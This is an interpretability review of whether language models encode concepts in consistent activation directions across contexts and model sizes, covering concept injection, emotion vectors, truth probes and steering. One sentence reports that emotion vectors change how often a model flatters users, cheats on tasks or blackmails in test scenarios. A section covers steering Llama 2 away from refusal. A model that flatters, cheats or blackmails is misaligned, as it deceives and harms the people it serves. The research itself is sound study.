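The subtraction removes the offset $b$ and whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the words "Tell me about". But $v_c$ also includes things specific to this prompt, such as the spelling of "bread", and these stay at full size. Averaging over 100 varied texts about bread would shrink them to about a tenth of that size.

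So the recipe averages only the baseline. Because only one input is about bread, making the vector doesn't require bread to have the same direction in different inputs. Researchers assume that it does when they add the vector to a different prompt and expect it to mean "bread" there too.

The 500 vectors also have a lot in common. Their pairwise cosines average 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.28. For random vectors in 5,376 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.014, and it would reach 0.28 only if there were just 12 or 13 dimensions. The main axis along which the vectors differ accounts for 18% of their variance and seems to run from vague or uncertain content to concrete facts. The vector for bread therefore contains much that would also appear in the vector for cheese.

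### Detecting and naming an injected concept

Lindsey (2026) introduced the recipe in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared online in 2025. He worked with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic doesn't disclose their sizes, but they are presumably much larger than GPT-2 XL.

Lindsey tested whether models can report on their own activations. He told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added a concept vector while the model processed the question and generated its answer. He counted a trial as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and remained coherent.

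He tested 50 random words on nine production versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. The other models succeeded less often, and their success rates did not closely follow their general capability. When he injected nothing, none of the models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

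In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers multiplied the vectors by 4, added them at layer 37, and ran 100 trials per concept. On average, the model detected the injection in 38.2% of trials, with no false alarms. The rate varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials and never detected 63 others. When it detected an injection, it named the right concept 46.9% of the time for the concepts it rarely detected and 66.1% of the time for those it detected most often.

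Detection alone is weak evidence about the direction of a concept, because the model only has to notice that something is unusual. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 also detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, though these vectors had to be much longer. Reversing a concept vector's sign made little difference to how often the model noticed it. In Gemma, the researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, then injected the same difference with its sign reversed. The model detected both injections for 23% of the pairs. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect an injection even when they cannot reliably identify its content.

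Naming is more relevant because the vector comes from a request to talk about bread, but it leads the model to name bread in a conversation that never mentions it. If the model represented bread in unrelated directions in these two contexts, the vector probably wouldn't produce the right word.

But the directions don't have to match closely, because "bread" only has to score higher than the other candidates. The vector may also promote the word "bread" without being the direction in which the model represents bread. The recipe makes this fairly likely, because it records the activation just before the model talks about the concept. The Gemma researchers consider it unsurprising that a model can output "bread" after a "bread" direction is added in a late layer. When they forced the model to name a concept by starting its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", it did better the later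 the layer in which they injected the vector.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. If the model names the wrong concept, the direction may differ between the two prompts, or the single prompt may have left too much noise in the vector. Sometimes the problem is in the model's reporting. The researchers trained one extra vector, used for every concept, to make the model report injections more readily. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised the rate of detecting and correctly naming the concept by 55 percentage points. Because the extra vector was always the same, the information about which concept was injected must have come from the concept vectors.

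A vector can also affect a model's replies without the model detecting it. Gemma never detected the vector for irony, but in one of its denials it compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke". The low success rates in both studies are therefore weak evidence against a shared direction.

Two of Lindsey's other experiments test the vectors without relying on detection. In one, he added a concept vector to the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model, in separate trials, which word it was thinking about and what the sentence said. All the Claude models he tested did well above chance on both questions. A vector from a "Tell me about" prompt therefore kept some of its meaning when added to the tokens of quite different sentences.

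In the other experiment, he injected nothing and asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured the cosine between the model's activations on the sentence and the vector for aquariums. The cosine was higher when he told the model to think about aquariums than when he told it not to, but in the second case it was still slightly above the level for other words. This held for all the models.

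This is the two studies' best evidence for a shared direction, because the model produced the activations itself. Attention heads may have copied the concept from the instruction, but that would fit Jorgensen's argument that heads can carry a feature between tokens if its direction is constant.

It is not evidence that the directions are the same, though. Suppose the model's direction for aquariums while copying the sentence had a cosine of 0.3 with its direction in the "Tell me about" prompt. Averaged over many words and sentences, a similarity of that size would stand out clearly from the baseline. But the part of one direction perpendicular to the other would still account for 91% of its squared length.

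### Emotions averaged over stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a method much closer to Jorgensen's original. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

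Using the same 100 topics for every emotion balances the data, as White balanced smiling and sex in his photographs, so the subtraction removes the topics along with the offset. It also removes anything emotional stories have in common, such as a direction for "a character feels something strongly". To reduce other unwanted features, Sofroniew and colleagues found the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral conversations and removed these from the emotion vectors. Their main findings were the same without this step.

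The researchers then tested the vectors on texts very unlike the stories. In large collections of documents and conversations, the passages that scored highest for an emotion illustrated that emotion. The researchers also wrote 12 user messages that described a situation without naming the emotion. One user had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice, and another had forgotten their mother's birthday. On the token just before the model's reply, the vector for the intended emotion generally stood out.

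A subtler test changed only the dose in a message from a user who reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. In the late layers, the activations scored higher on the "terrified" vector for the dangerous dose. The two messages are otherwise identical and neither contains a word for fear, so the vector can't just be responding to the vocabulary of frightening stories. Jorgensen's genre experiments could not rule out this kind of explanation.

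However, the vectors measure different things at different tokens. The "loving" vector was active on the token just before the reply in all 12 situations, including the eviction and a break-in, probably because the reply was going to be sympathetic. In another set of eight messages, scores on this token had a correlation of 0.87 with scores during the reply, while scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of 0.59 with them. An average over activations from the token before the reply would therefore mostly capture the emotion of the reply, which may differ from the user's.

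For the steering test, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each of 64 activities an Elo score, the rating used in chess. They then added an emotion vector to the tokens that named half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of these activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would choose an activity with a 212-point lead about 77% of the time.

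They repeated this with 35 emotions. Steering with an emotion vector changed the model's preferences more if the vector's activity had correlated more strongly with those preferences before steering (correlation 0.85). They steered strongly, adding a vector half as long as a typical activation at several layers. They also report that emotion vectors influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on its tasks or blackmails someone in test scenarios.

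These results are good evidence that an emotion's activations in stories, users' messages and lists of activities share a component. If they didn't, an average over stories could hardly predict and change the model's choice between activities. But this component may be small. In the earlier example of partial agreement, directions with pairwise cosines of only 0.2 had a stable average. Such an average could easily pass these tests, because the tests only compare one emotion with another, or a high dose with a low one.

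Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that continuously tracks what a character feels, but did not find one. The emotion vectors don't do this because they respond to whatever emotion matters at the current point in the text. For the search, the researchers wrote dialogues in which a character has a certain emotion but may hide it or talk about something else, and trained a single probe on five kinds of dialogue. On held-out dialogues, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing.

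On ordinary documents, however, the passages the probe scored highest contained little discernible emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of its training data. As with the joint probes for truth, success on several kinds of text at once did not establish a shared direction. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may not store a character's lasting emotion in a linear form at all, and may instead look it up through attention when it becomes relevant. Claude may therefore represent fear that is relevant to the current passage in a consistent direction, even if it does not represent a character's lasting fear that way.

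Vectors made from dialogues instead of stories gave similar results, which suggests that the findings do not depend on the story format. But Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the model represents the current speaker's emotions differently from the other speaker's. Averaging over both would blend these representations, even if every text in the dataset were about the same emotion.

### Text vectors and images

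In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) compared vectors from words with the activations for pictures. They used the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which is much closer in size to GPT-2 XL than the other models in this section are. The model cuts an image into patches, and a separate network turns each patch into a vector. These vectors pass through the same layers as the vectors for words.

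For text, Wybitul and colleagues adapted Lindsey's method. They recorded the activation on the word itself, such as "octopus", because in early layers the information has not yet spread to later tokens. They then subtracted the average activation over 100 baseline words. For images, they subtracted the average patch activation of a plain grey picture and combined the image's patch activations into one vector, giving more weight to the patches that best matched the word.

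To find out which images match a text vector, they started with a grey picture and adjusted it in 600 steps to raise the cosine between the picture's vector and the word's. Then they asked GPT-5, which had played no part in making the picture, what it showed. The test is whether a picture that matches the "octopus" vector also looks like an octopus, since a high cosine isn't evidence when the procedure is designed to raise it.

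They did this for more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. The table shows approximately how often GPT-5 recognised the concept in pictures made at layer 1, with and without a hint such as "What animal is in the image?":

| Category | With a hint | Without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 70% | almost never |
| Animals | over 50% | 45% |
| Activities | 50% | 15% |
| Celebrations | 30% | almost never |
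| Famous people | almost never | almost never |

The result for animals is the most convincing because there are many animals to choose from and GPT-5 recognised them nearly as often without the hint. The result for seasons is weaker because guessing among four answers would be right about a quarter of the time.

Some pictures also contained the concept's written name or other words describing it. These pictures connect a word to an image of text, a much smaller step than connecting it to an animal's appearance. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these pictures, but they note that the successes for objects and cities without a hint often contained such text.

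A recognisable octopus shows that the text vector and the activations for pictures of octopuses have something in common. What they share may be only a small part of the representation, because 600 steps of adjustment can exaggerate it. Failures are even less informative, as Wybitul and colleagues point out, because the search may miss a matching picture that exists. They therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound.

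The match at layer 1 is surprising, since earlier studies had found that text and images align only in the middle and late layers. But the model has hardly begun to process its input at layer 1, so the match may mostly reflect where training placed the patch vectors relative to the word vectors.

GPT-5 recognised almost nothing in the pictures from layers 15 and 20, in the middle of the model, where researchers often average activations and steer. Recognition partly recovered in layers 25 and 30, mainly for animals, celebrations and cities. The drop may be specific to Gemma, because pictures of animals made with another model, InternVL 3 8B, remained recognisable in the middle layers.

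In a smaller test, Wybitul and colleagues also compared the text vectors for "apple" and "orange" with the activations for 100 photographs of apples, 100 of oranges and 100 images of random noise. In the early and late layers of Gemma, the vector for each fruit had a higher average cosine similarity with photographs of that fruit than with photographs of the other. In InternVL, this was true in all layers. This tests transfer between very different inputs, although it covers only two concepts.

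In Gemma, the cosines changed sharply from layer to layer and were sometimes negative even for matching pairs. Taken literally, a negative cosine between the word "apple" and a photograph of an apple would mean that their vectors point in partly opposite directions. In the middle layers, both fruit vectors were more similar to random noise than to any photograph.

An offset may explain this. Suppose the first two coordinates stand for "apple" and "orange", and the third for whatever distinguishes photographs from a plain grey picture. Let the text vector for "apple" be (1, 0, −0.5), the vector for a photograph of an apple be (1, 0, 4), and the vector for a photograph of an orange be (0, 1, 4). The text vector then has a cosine of −0.22 with the apple photograph and −0.43 with the orange photograph. Both are negative, even though "apple" has exactly the same direction in the text and the photograph.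 Subtracting the average for oranges from the average for apples, separately for text and for photographs, would cancel the offset. The cosine between the two differences would then better measure how far words and pictures share a direction.

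## What changes as models grow

The evidence on shared directions comes from models ranging from GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, to Claude models whose size Anthropic doesn't disclose. The researchers also studied different features, on different inputs, with different tests, so any trend across these results may not be due to model size.

| Feature | Range of inputs | Parameters | Main tests | Did the direction hold? |
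|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre and sentiment | Very similar stories; toy and real film reviews | 0.1 to 6 billion | Classification, steering, replacing one component | Largely on similar texts, only partly from toy to real reviews |
| Truth | Topics, negation, answers to questions, conversations | 1 to 70 billion | Trying probes on new kinds of text | Yes for simple facts with balanced data, mostly not between kinds of question |
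| Behaviours | Multiple-choice questions about one behaviour | 7 to 14 billion | Cosines of single prompts with the average, steering | Depended on the behaviour, with mean cosines of about 0.5 at best |
| Fifty concepts | Eight neutral texts | 7 to 9 billion | Cosines between the directions that best promote a concept | No, but these need not be the directions that represent it |
| Single concepts and emotions | Short prompts, stories, user messages, pictures | 4 and 27 billion, and Claude | Naming injected concepts, scoring new texts, steering | Shared at least in part, but nobody measured how large a part |

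Differences between the tests are a better explanation than model size for why directions appear to be shared in small models, differ at around 8 billion parameters, and be shared again in the largest models. Researchers compared directions from single inputs, a strict test, mainly in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Claude, they used tests that directions could pass with only a modest shared component.

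Results also vary a great deal within a single model, depending on the feature, the inputs and the layer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, single prompts agreed with the average much better for some behaviours than for others. In Pythia-1.4b, the averaged sentiment direction worked far better on toy reviews than on real ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a truth probe could fail or succeed on negated statements depending on the layer. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, the directions that best promote a concept had very low cosine similarity across texts, but one fixed vector per concept still steered the same models fairly well.

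A comparison can therefore show the effect of size only if it keeps these four things the same. Three of the comparisons already described come close. GPT-2 XL treated reworded questions more alike than GPT-2 small did, and the largest LLaMA-2 model separated true from false along the same direction for more kinds of statement than the smaller ones did. In Gemma 3, however, a conversation changed the representation of factuality more in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 4-billion-parameter one.

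### Two predictions

Larger models might more often represent a feature in the same direction across inputs because they form more abstract features. Working out that "Paris is not in Japan" is true takes more steps than recognising a familiar pair of names, and a model with more layers and neurons can take more steps. If it computes a single feature for "true", its later layers don't need a separate feature for each way of wording a claim.

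Larger models might also share directions across contexts less, because, as Jorgensen argued, they have room for context-specific ones. A large model could use one direction for fantasy in children's books and another for fantasy in video-game dialogue. This might help it predict the next word, since the two kinds of text use different vocabulary.

Both predictions can be true of the same model. Suppose every fantasy text contains a shared direction $f$ and a second direction $g_i$ that depends on the context, all perpendicular and of length 1. The sums $f + g_i$ for two different contexts have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. But the average of these sums over ten contexts is $f$ plus a remainder of length $1/\sqrt{10}$, and its cosine with $f$ is 0.95. Context-specific features would seriously distort the average only if they replaced the shared one or if the data came from very few contexts.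 With a single context, the cosine with $f$ would be 0.71.

### How much room a wider model has

Garg and colleagues calculated how many features a layer can hold if a linear readout has to recover each of them. Their construction chooses directions at random. If each of the $d$ entries of a vector is $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ with random signs, the chance that two such vectors have a cosine beyond $\pm\mu$ is at most

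$$2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$$

In $d$ dimensions, the probability that two random directions have a cosine similarity above $\mu$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. For $\mu = 0.1$, this bound is about 1 in 1,500 in the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, and about 1 in $2 \times 10^{26}$ in the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3. A set of $m$ directions has roughly $m^2/2$ pairs, and every pair can stay within the limit $\mu$ if $m$ is below about $e^{d\mu^2/4}$. The number of available directions therefore grows exponentially with the width $d$.

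How small $\mu$ must be depends on how many features are active at once. If $k$ features are active, each at a strength of at most 1, they can add as much as $k\mu$ of interference to the readout of any one feature. Setting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ keeps this error to at most $\epsilon$, so a width proportional to $k^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ is enough for $m$ features. Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement with linear readouts can do much better in the worst case, because the width needed grows at least as fast as $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$.

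The number of guaranteed directions falls sharply as more features are active at once, because of the factor $k^2$. With 12,288 dimensions and a tolerated error of 0.5, the construction guarantees about $2 \times 10^{13}$ directions if 5 features are active, but only about 2,200 if 10 are active, which is fewer than the 12,288 directions that can be exactly perpendicular. Real interference is usually milder than the guarantee assumes, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. But a larger model may also have more features active on each token, which would use up some of the room gained from its extra dimensions.

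These results show what is possible, but not what training produces. A wide model could use its extra room for context-specific versions of "fantasy" or for thousands of facts that a smaller model doesn't store, or it could leave it unused.

Garg and colleagues show that separate features can have almost the same direction, rather than nearly perpendicular ones. Their construction uses unit vectors $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, $a$ and $b$, all perpendicular to one another. The vector $c_i + 3a$ represents feature $i$, and $c_i + 3b$ reads it. The readout for feature $i$ gives exactly 1 for that feature and 0 for every other. Yet the directions of any two features have a cosine of 0.9, and each readout has a cosine of only 0.1 with the feature it reads.

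So two directions for fantasy, one from narration and one from dialogue, could have a cosine of 0.9 even if the model treated them as separate features. But the construction needs long vectors (here of length $\sqrt{10}$). Garg and colleagues show that if all features and readouts have lengths near 1 and the readouts are accurate, different features must be nearly perpendicular and each readout must lie close to its own feature.

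### The same text in several languages

Translating a text changes its wording while keeping its meaning fixed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) uses translations to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. The researchers described each model's processing in terms of sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, then recorded which features were active anywhere in each version.

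Overlap was the number of features active in both versions of a text divided by the number active in either. If 60 features are active in both the English and the French text, 40 only in the English and 50 only in the French, the overlap is 60/150, or 0.4. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Haiku's features also generalised better across languages, especially between languages with different alphabets. Overlap between languages was highest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific.

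An experiment on Haiku alone suggests that the shared features have the same function in each language. The researchers replaced the "antonym" features in English, French and Chinese prompts with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and the model then gave a suitable synonym in each language. But they had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, so the result doesn't show that the substitution matched what the model ordinarily does.

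These results favour the prediction that larger models share more. They are also relevant to averaging, because each sparse feature has a fixed direction across texts. But the method requires this, so it may assign two slightly different directions to a single feature. The two models also had separate sets of features, and a coarser set might show more overlap. Comparing averages directly, such as the average change from neutral to sad text in English and in Chinese, would not depend on how well the sparse features fit.

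Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that overlap between translations also increases with the length of the text. They conclude, from what they describe as preliminary work, that models build up a richer representation as they read, and that the increase is not just due to longer texts activating more irrelevant features. They measured overlap separately for the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. These sentences are about equally long on average, so irrelevant features should have produced about the same overlap for both, but it was higher for the last sentences. For unrelated paragraphs, overlap was higher for the first sentences, which irrelevant features would not explain either. For averaging, this is a reason to compare models on the same texts and at the same positions.

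Model family may also confound comparisons of size. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared five open models. Gemma already shared about 90% of its features across languages, whereas in Qwen the shared fraction started lower and rose with depth. The two Qwen models behaved very similarly. If families differ this much, comparing two models can't isolate the effect of size unless they have the same architecture and training data. Anthropic doesn't name the smaller model it compared with Haiku, so outsiders can't check whether the two meet this condition.

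### When the context changes the meaning

Translations test whether a model ignores differences that don't matter. *Context Is King* (2026) tests the opposite ability, changing a representation when the context calls for it. Its prompts impose a new order on familiar concepts, such as the months or the signs of the zodiac, and the researchers check whether the activations rearrange into a ring in that order.

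Within each model family, the match with the imposed order improved with size. It was close to zero in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (0.08) and reversed in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Small models often formed only part of a ring, which crossed itself, while large instruction-tuned models formed clean circles. When the researchers replaced activations to move a concept around the ring, the large models' answers changed accordingly under both orders tested, but the small models' did so under only one. Instruction tuning made the effect appear at smaller sizes but wasn't the cause, since a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model without it also rearranged the concepts.

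Averaging activations over prompts with the usual calendar and prompts with an imposed one would therefore mix different arrangements of the months, and this problem would be worse in a large model than in a small one that hardly responds to the new order. This seems to support the prediction that larger models share less, although the imposed order does change what "the next month" means, so a model that ignored it would be making a mistake. The same explanation could apply to the Gemma 3 conversations if the larger models were better at keeping up the role the conversation gave them.

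The results for translations and for imposed orders are compatible, because in both, the larger models' representations depend more on the text's meaning and less on its surface form. This implies that when researchers average activations, differences in wording should cause fewer problems in larger models, but differences in what the context implies could cause more.

Context also affects some concepts more than others. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, treat each concept as a cloud of points, one for each context, and measure how contexts move it. In six model families of varying sizes, contexts moved each concept differently, and how much the movements varied was related to how concrete the concept's word is. Movements in one model predicted movements in another better than chance, so at least some of the variation comes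 from the concept itself. Comparisons between model sizes should therefore use the same concepts.

### Negation from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested the truth direction in larger and smaller Llama models. For each of six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, they trained probes on ordinary statements and tried them on the negated statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5.

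In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to general capability rather than size, and the results fit that explanation better. The newer 8-billion-parameter model did as well as the older 13-billion-parameter one, and instruction tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model from five topics to six without changing its size.

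The trend could appear even if the direction of truth were no more consistent in the better models. According to Bürger and colleagues, a difference-in-means probe trained on ordinary statements works on negated ones whenever the general truth direction $t_G$ is longer than the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$. If $t_G$ were 0.9 times as long as $t_P$ in a small model and 1.1 times as long in a large one, the probe would fail in the small model and work in the large one, even though $t_G$ was the same for both kinds of statement in each model.

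A poor choice of layer could also explain some of the failures in Llama-2-7B. Bao and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. This separation had a clear peak in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Llama-2-7B it did so only for the statements about Spanish words. A fairer comparison would train on both ordinary and negated statements, then test on new topics at every layer.

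### Steering strength by size

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well contrastive activation addition works in the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They made the vectors from questions with two answers, one that refuses a harmful request and one that complies. Working one layer at a time, they added that layer's vector to every token and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed.

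The largest effect at any layer fell with size. They summarise it with the curve

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. Nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable constants can also pass exactly through three points like these, so the formula is a description of three models and not much of a law. Ali and colleagues tested only refusal and say that other topics might give different results.

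In another model family, Pythia, steering became stronger with size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 23 groups of concepts. Between the 160-million-parameter model and the 6.9-billion-parameter one, the number of groups that counted as steerable rose from 5 to 9, and the average effect on the target's probability grew about 3.4 times. Both levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest models may not have learned some of the concepts, which would make those concepts hard to steer whatever their directions.

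Steering also works in larger models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found positive effects on held-out examples in all five of its models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The effect was 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B, 7.1 in Qwen2.5-72B and 4.5 in Llama-70B, so the differences between families are much larger than any obvious effect of size. In the Qwen3 family, the study detected no trend with size up to 14 billion parameters. Lowering the numerical precision of a 32-billion-parameter model, a common way to save memory, hardly changed the effect (from 4.9 to 4.3).

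That study also counted how often steering passed a set criterion, but it searched a coarser grid of settings for the large models. The coarser search lowered their pass rates, so comparing pass rates alone would have made larger models look harder to steer.

### Why weaker steering need not mean an inconsistent direction

If steering really is weaker in a larger model, the reason may be that the model represents the feature in more varied directions across prompts, so the averaged vector fits each prompt's direction less well. But several other changes could weaken steering even if the direction were the same for every prompt.

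The length of the activations changes as models grow. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns an activation of length 50 by about 6°, but turns one of length 100 by only about 3°. LayerNorm removes most of the difference in length before the next layer processes the activation, so the angle largely determines the effect. Ali and colleagues set the length of each vector to the average length of the differences between paired answers. This makes the added vector comparable in size to the natural difference, but doesn't fix its size relative to the whole activation.

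The best layer for steering also changes with model size. In Llama 2, it was about 40% of the way through the model, or around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version and layer 32 of 80 in the largest. Layer 13 would be far too early in the largest model, so a study that uses the same layer number at every size can mistake a shift in the best layer for a loss of steerability. Ali and colleagues avoided this by testing every layer.

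A larger model does more computation after the intervention, which may counteract it. Ali and colleagues speculate that the later layers "drown out" the steering vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) observed models visibly compensating as they wrote. They asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability but began writing about body positions. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant answer, although the steering vector was still active.

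Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer like this in 3.8% of responses, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The researchers had adjusted the steering strength so that first attempts were about equally bad in each model, which makes the comparison fairer. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made by contrasting Wikipedia texts produced a similar rate (3.6%), so the recovery isn't limited to the sparse features they mainly used. When they switched off 26 features associated with self-correction, the rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%.

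In these cases, a fixed vector lost much of its effect during a single response, which is a separate issue from whether the concept's direction varies between prompts. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Gemma-2-27B, for example, recovered no more often than the much smaller models. Self-correction in the written response cannot explain the Llama 2 results, because the test measures only the next token. Any compensation there must happen within the remaining layers.

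Safety training may also explain why steering has less effect in larger models. In all three sizes of Llama 2, steering away from refusal had more effect than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. If larger models already refuse more reliably, a refusal vector can increase their refusals by less.

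Measuring the effect as a change in probability exaggerates this. Suppose a vector always raises the score of the refusing answer by 1 relative to the other answer. If a model refuses with a probability of 80%, the vector raises that to 91.6%, a gain of 11.6 percentage points. If a model starts at 98%, the vector raises that to 99.3%, a gain of 1.3 points. The second effect looks about one-ninth as large, although the vector changed the scores by the same amount.

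### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different results in experiments that compare a small and a large model from the same family:

| Explanation for weaker steering | What one would expect in the larger model |
|---|---|
| Directions vary more between inputs | A vector made from the same kind of text steers clearly better than a general average |
| Activations are longer | Steering recovers when the vector grows in proportion to them |
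| The best layer has moved | Steering recovers at another layer |
| Later layers compensate | The vector's effect on the activations shrinks over the following layers, even for a vector made from the same kind of text |
| Safety training leaves less room | The base model, before this training, remains easy to steer |
| The model is already near 100% | The change in scores stays the same while the change in probability falls |

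More than one of these explanations could be right, so it would also help to measure how closely the directions agree without steering. Braun and colleagues did this for single prompts in one model, and a natural next step would be to repeat the measurement in several sizes of one model family. If agreement fell with size, that would be evidence that directions are less consistent in larger models, but noise can also lower the cosines.

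To correct for the noise, one can compare averages from separate halves of the data. Let $c_{AA}$ be the cosine between feature vectors from two halves of the news articles, $c_{BB}$ the same for dialogue, and $c_{AB}$ the cosine between a vector from half of the news and one from half of the dialogue. If the noise in the halves is independent, the cosine between the underlying directions is approximately

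$$\frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_{AA}\,c_{BB}}}$$

If all three cosines are 0.6, the estimate is 1, and noise alone explains why the cosines are below 1. If the cosine is 0.9 between halves of the same kind of text but only 0.45 between news and dialogue, the estimate is 0.5, and the directions probably differ. The vectors should come from balanced pairs, since an answer letter or prompt format that occurs only in the news examples would also lower the estimate. The best layer can change with model size, so comparing two models requires the estimate for every layer of both, not just for one layer at the same depth.
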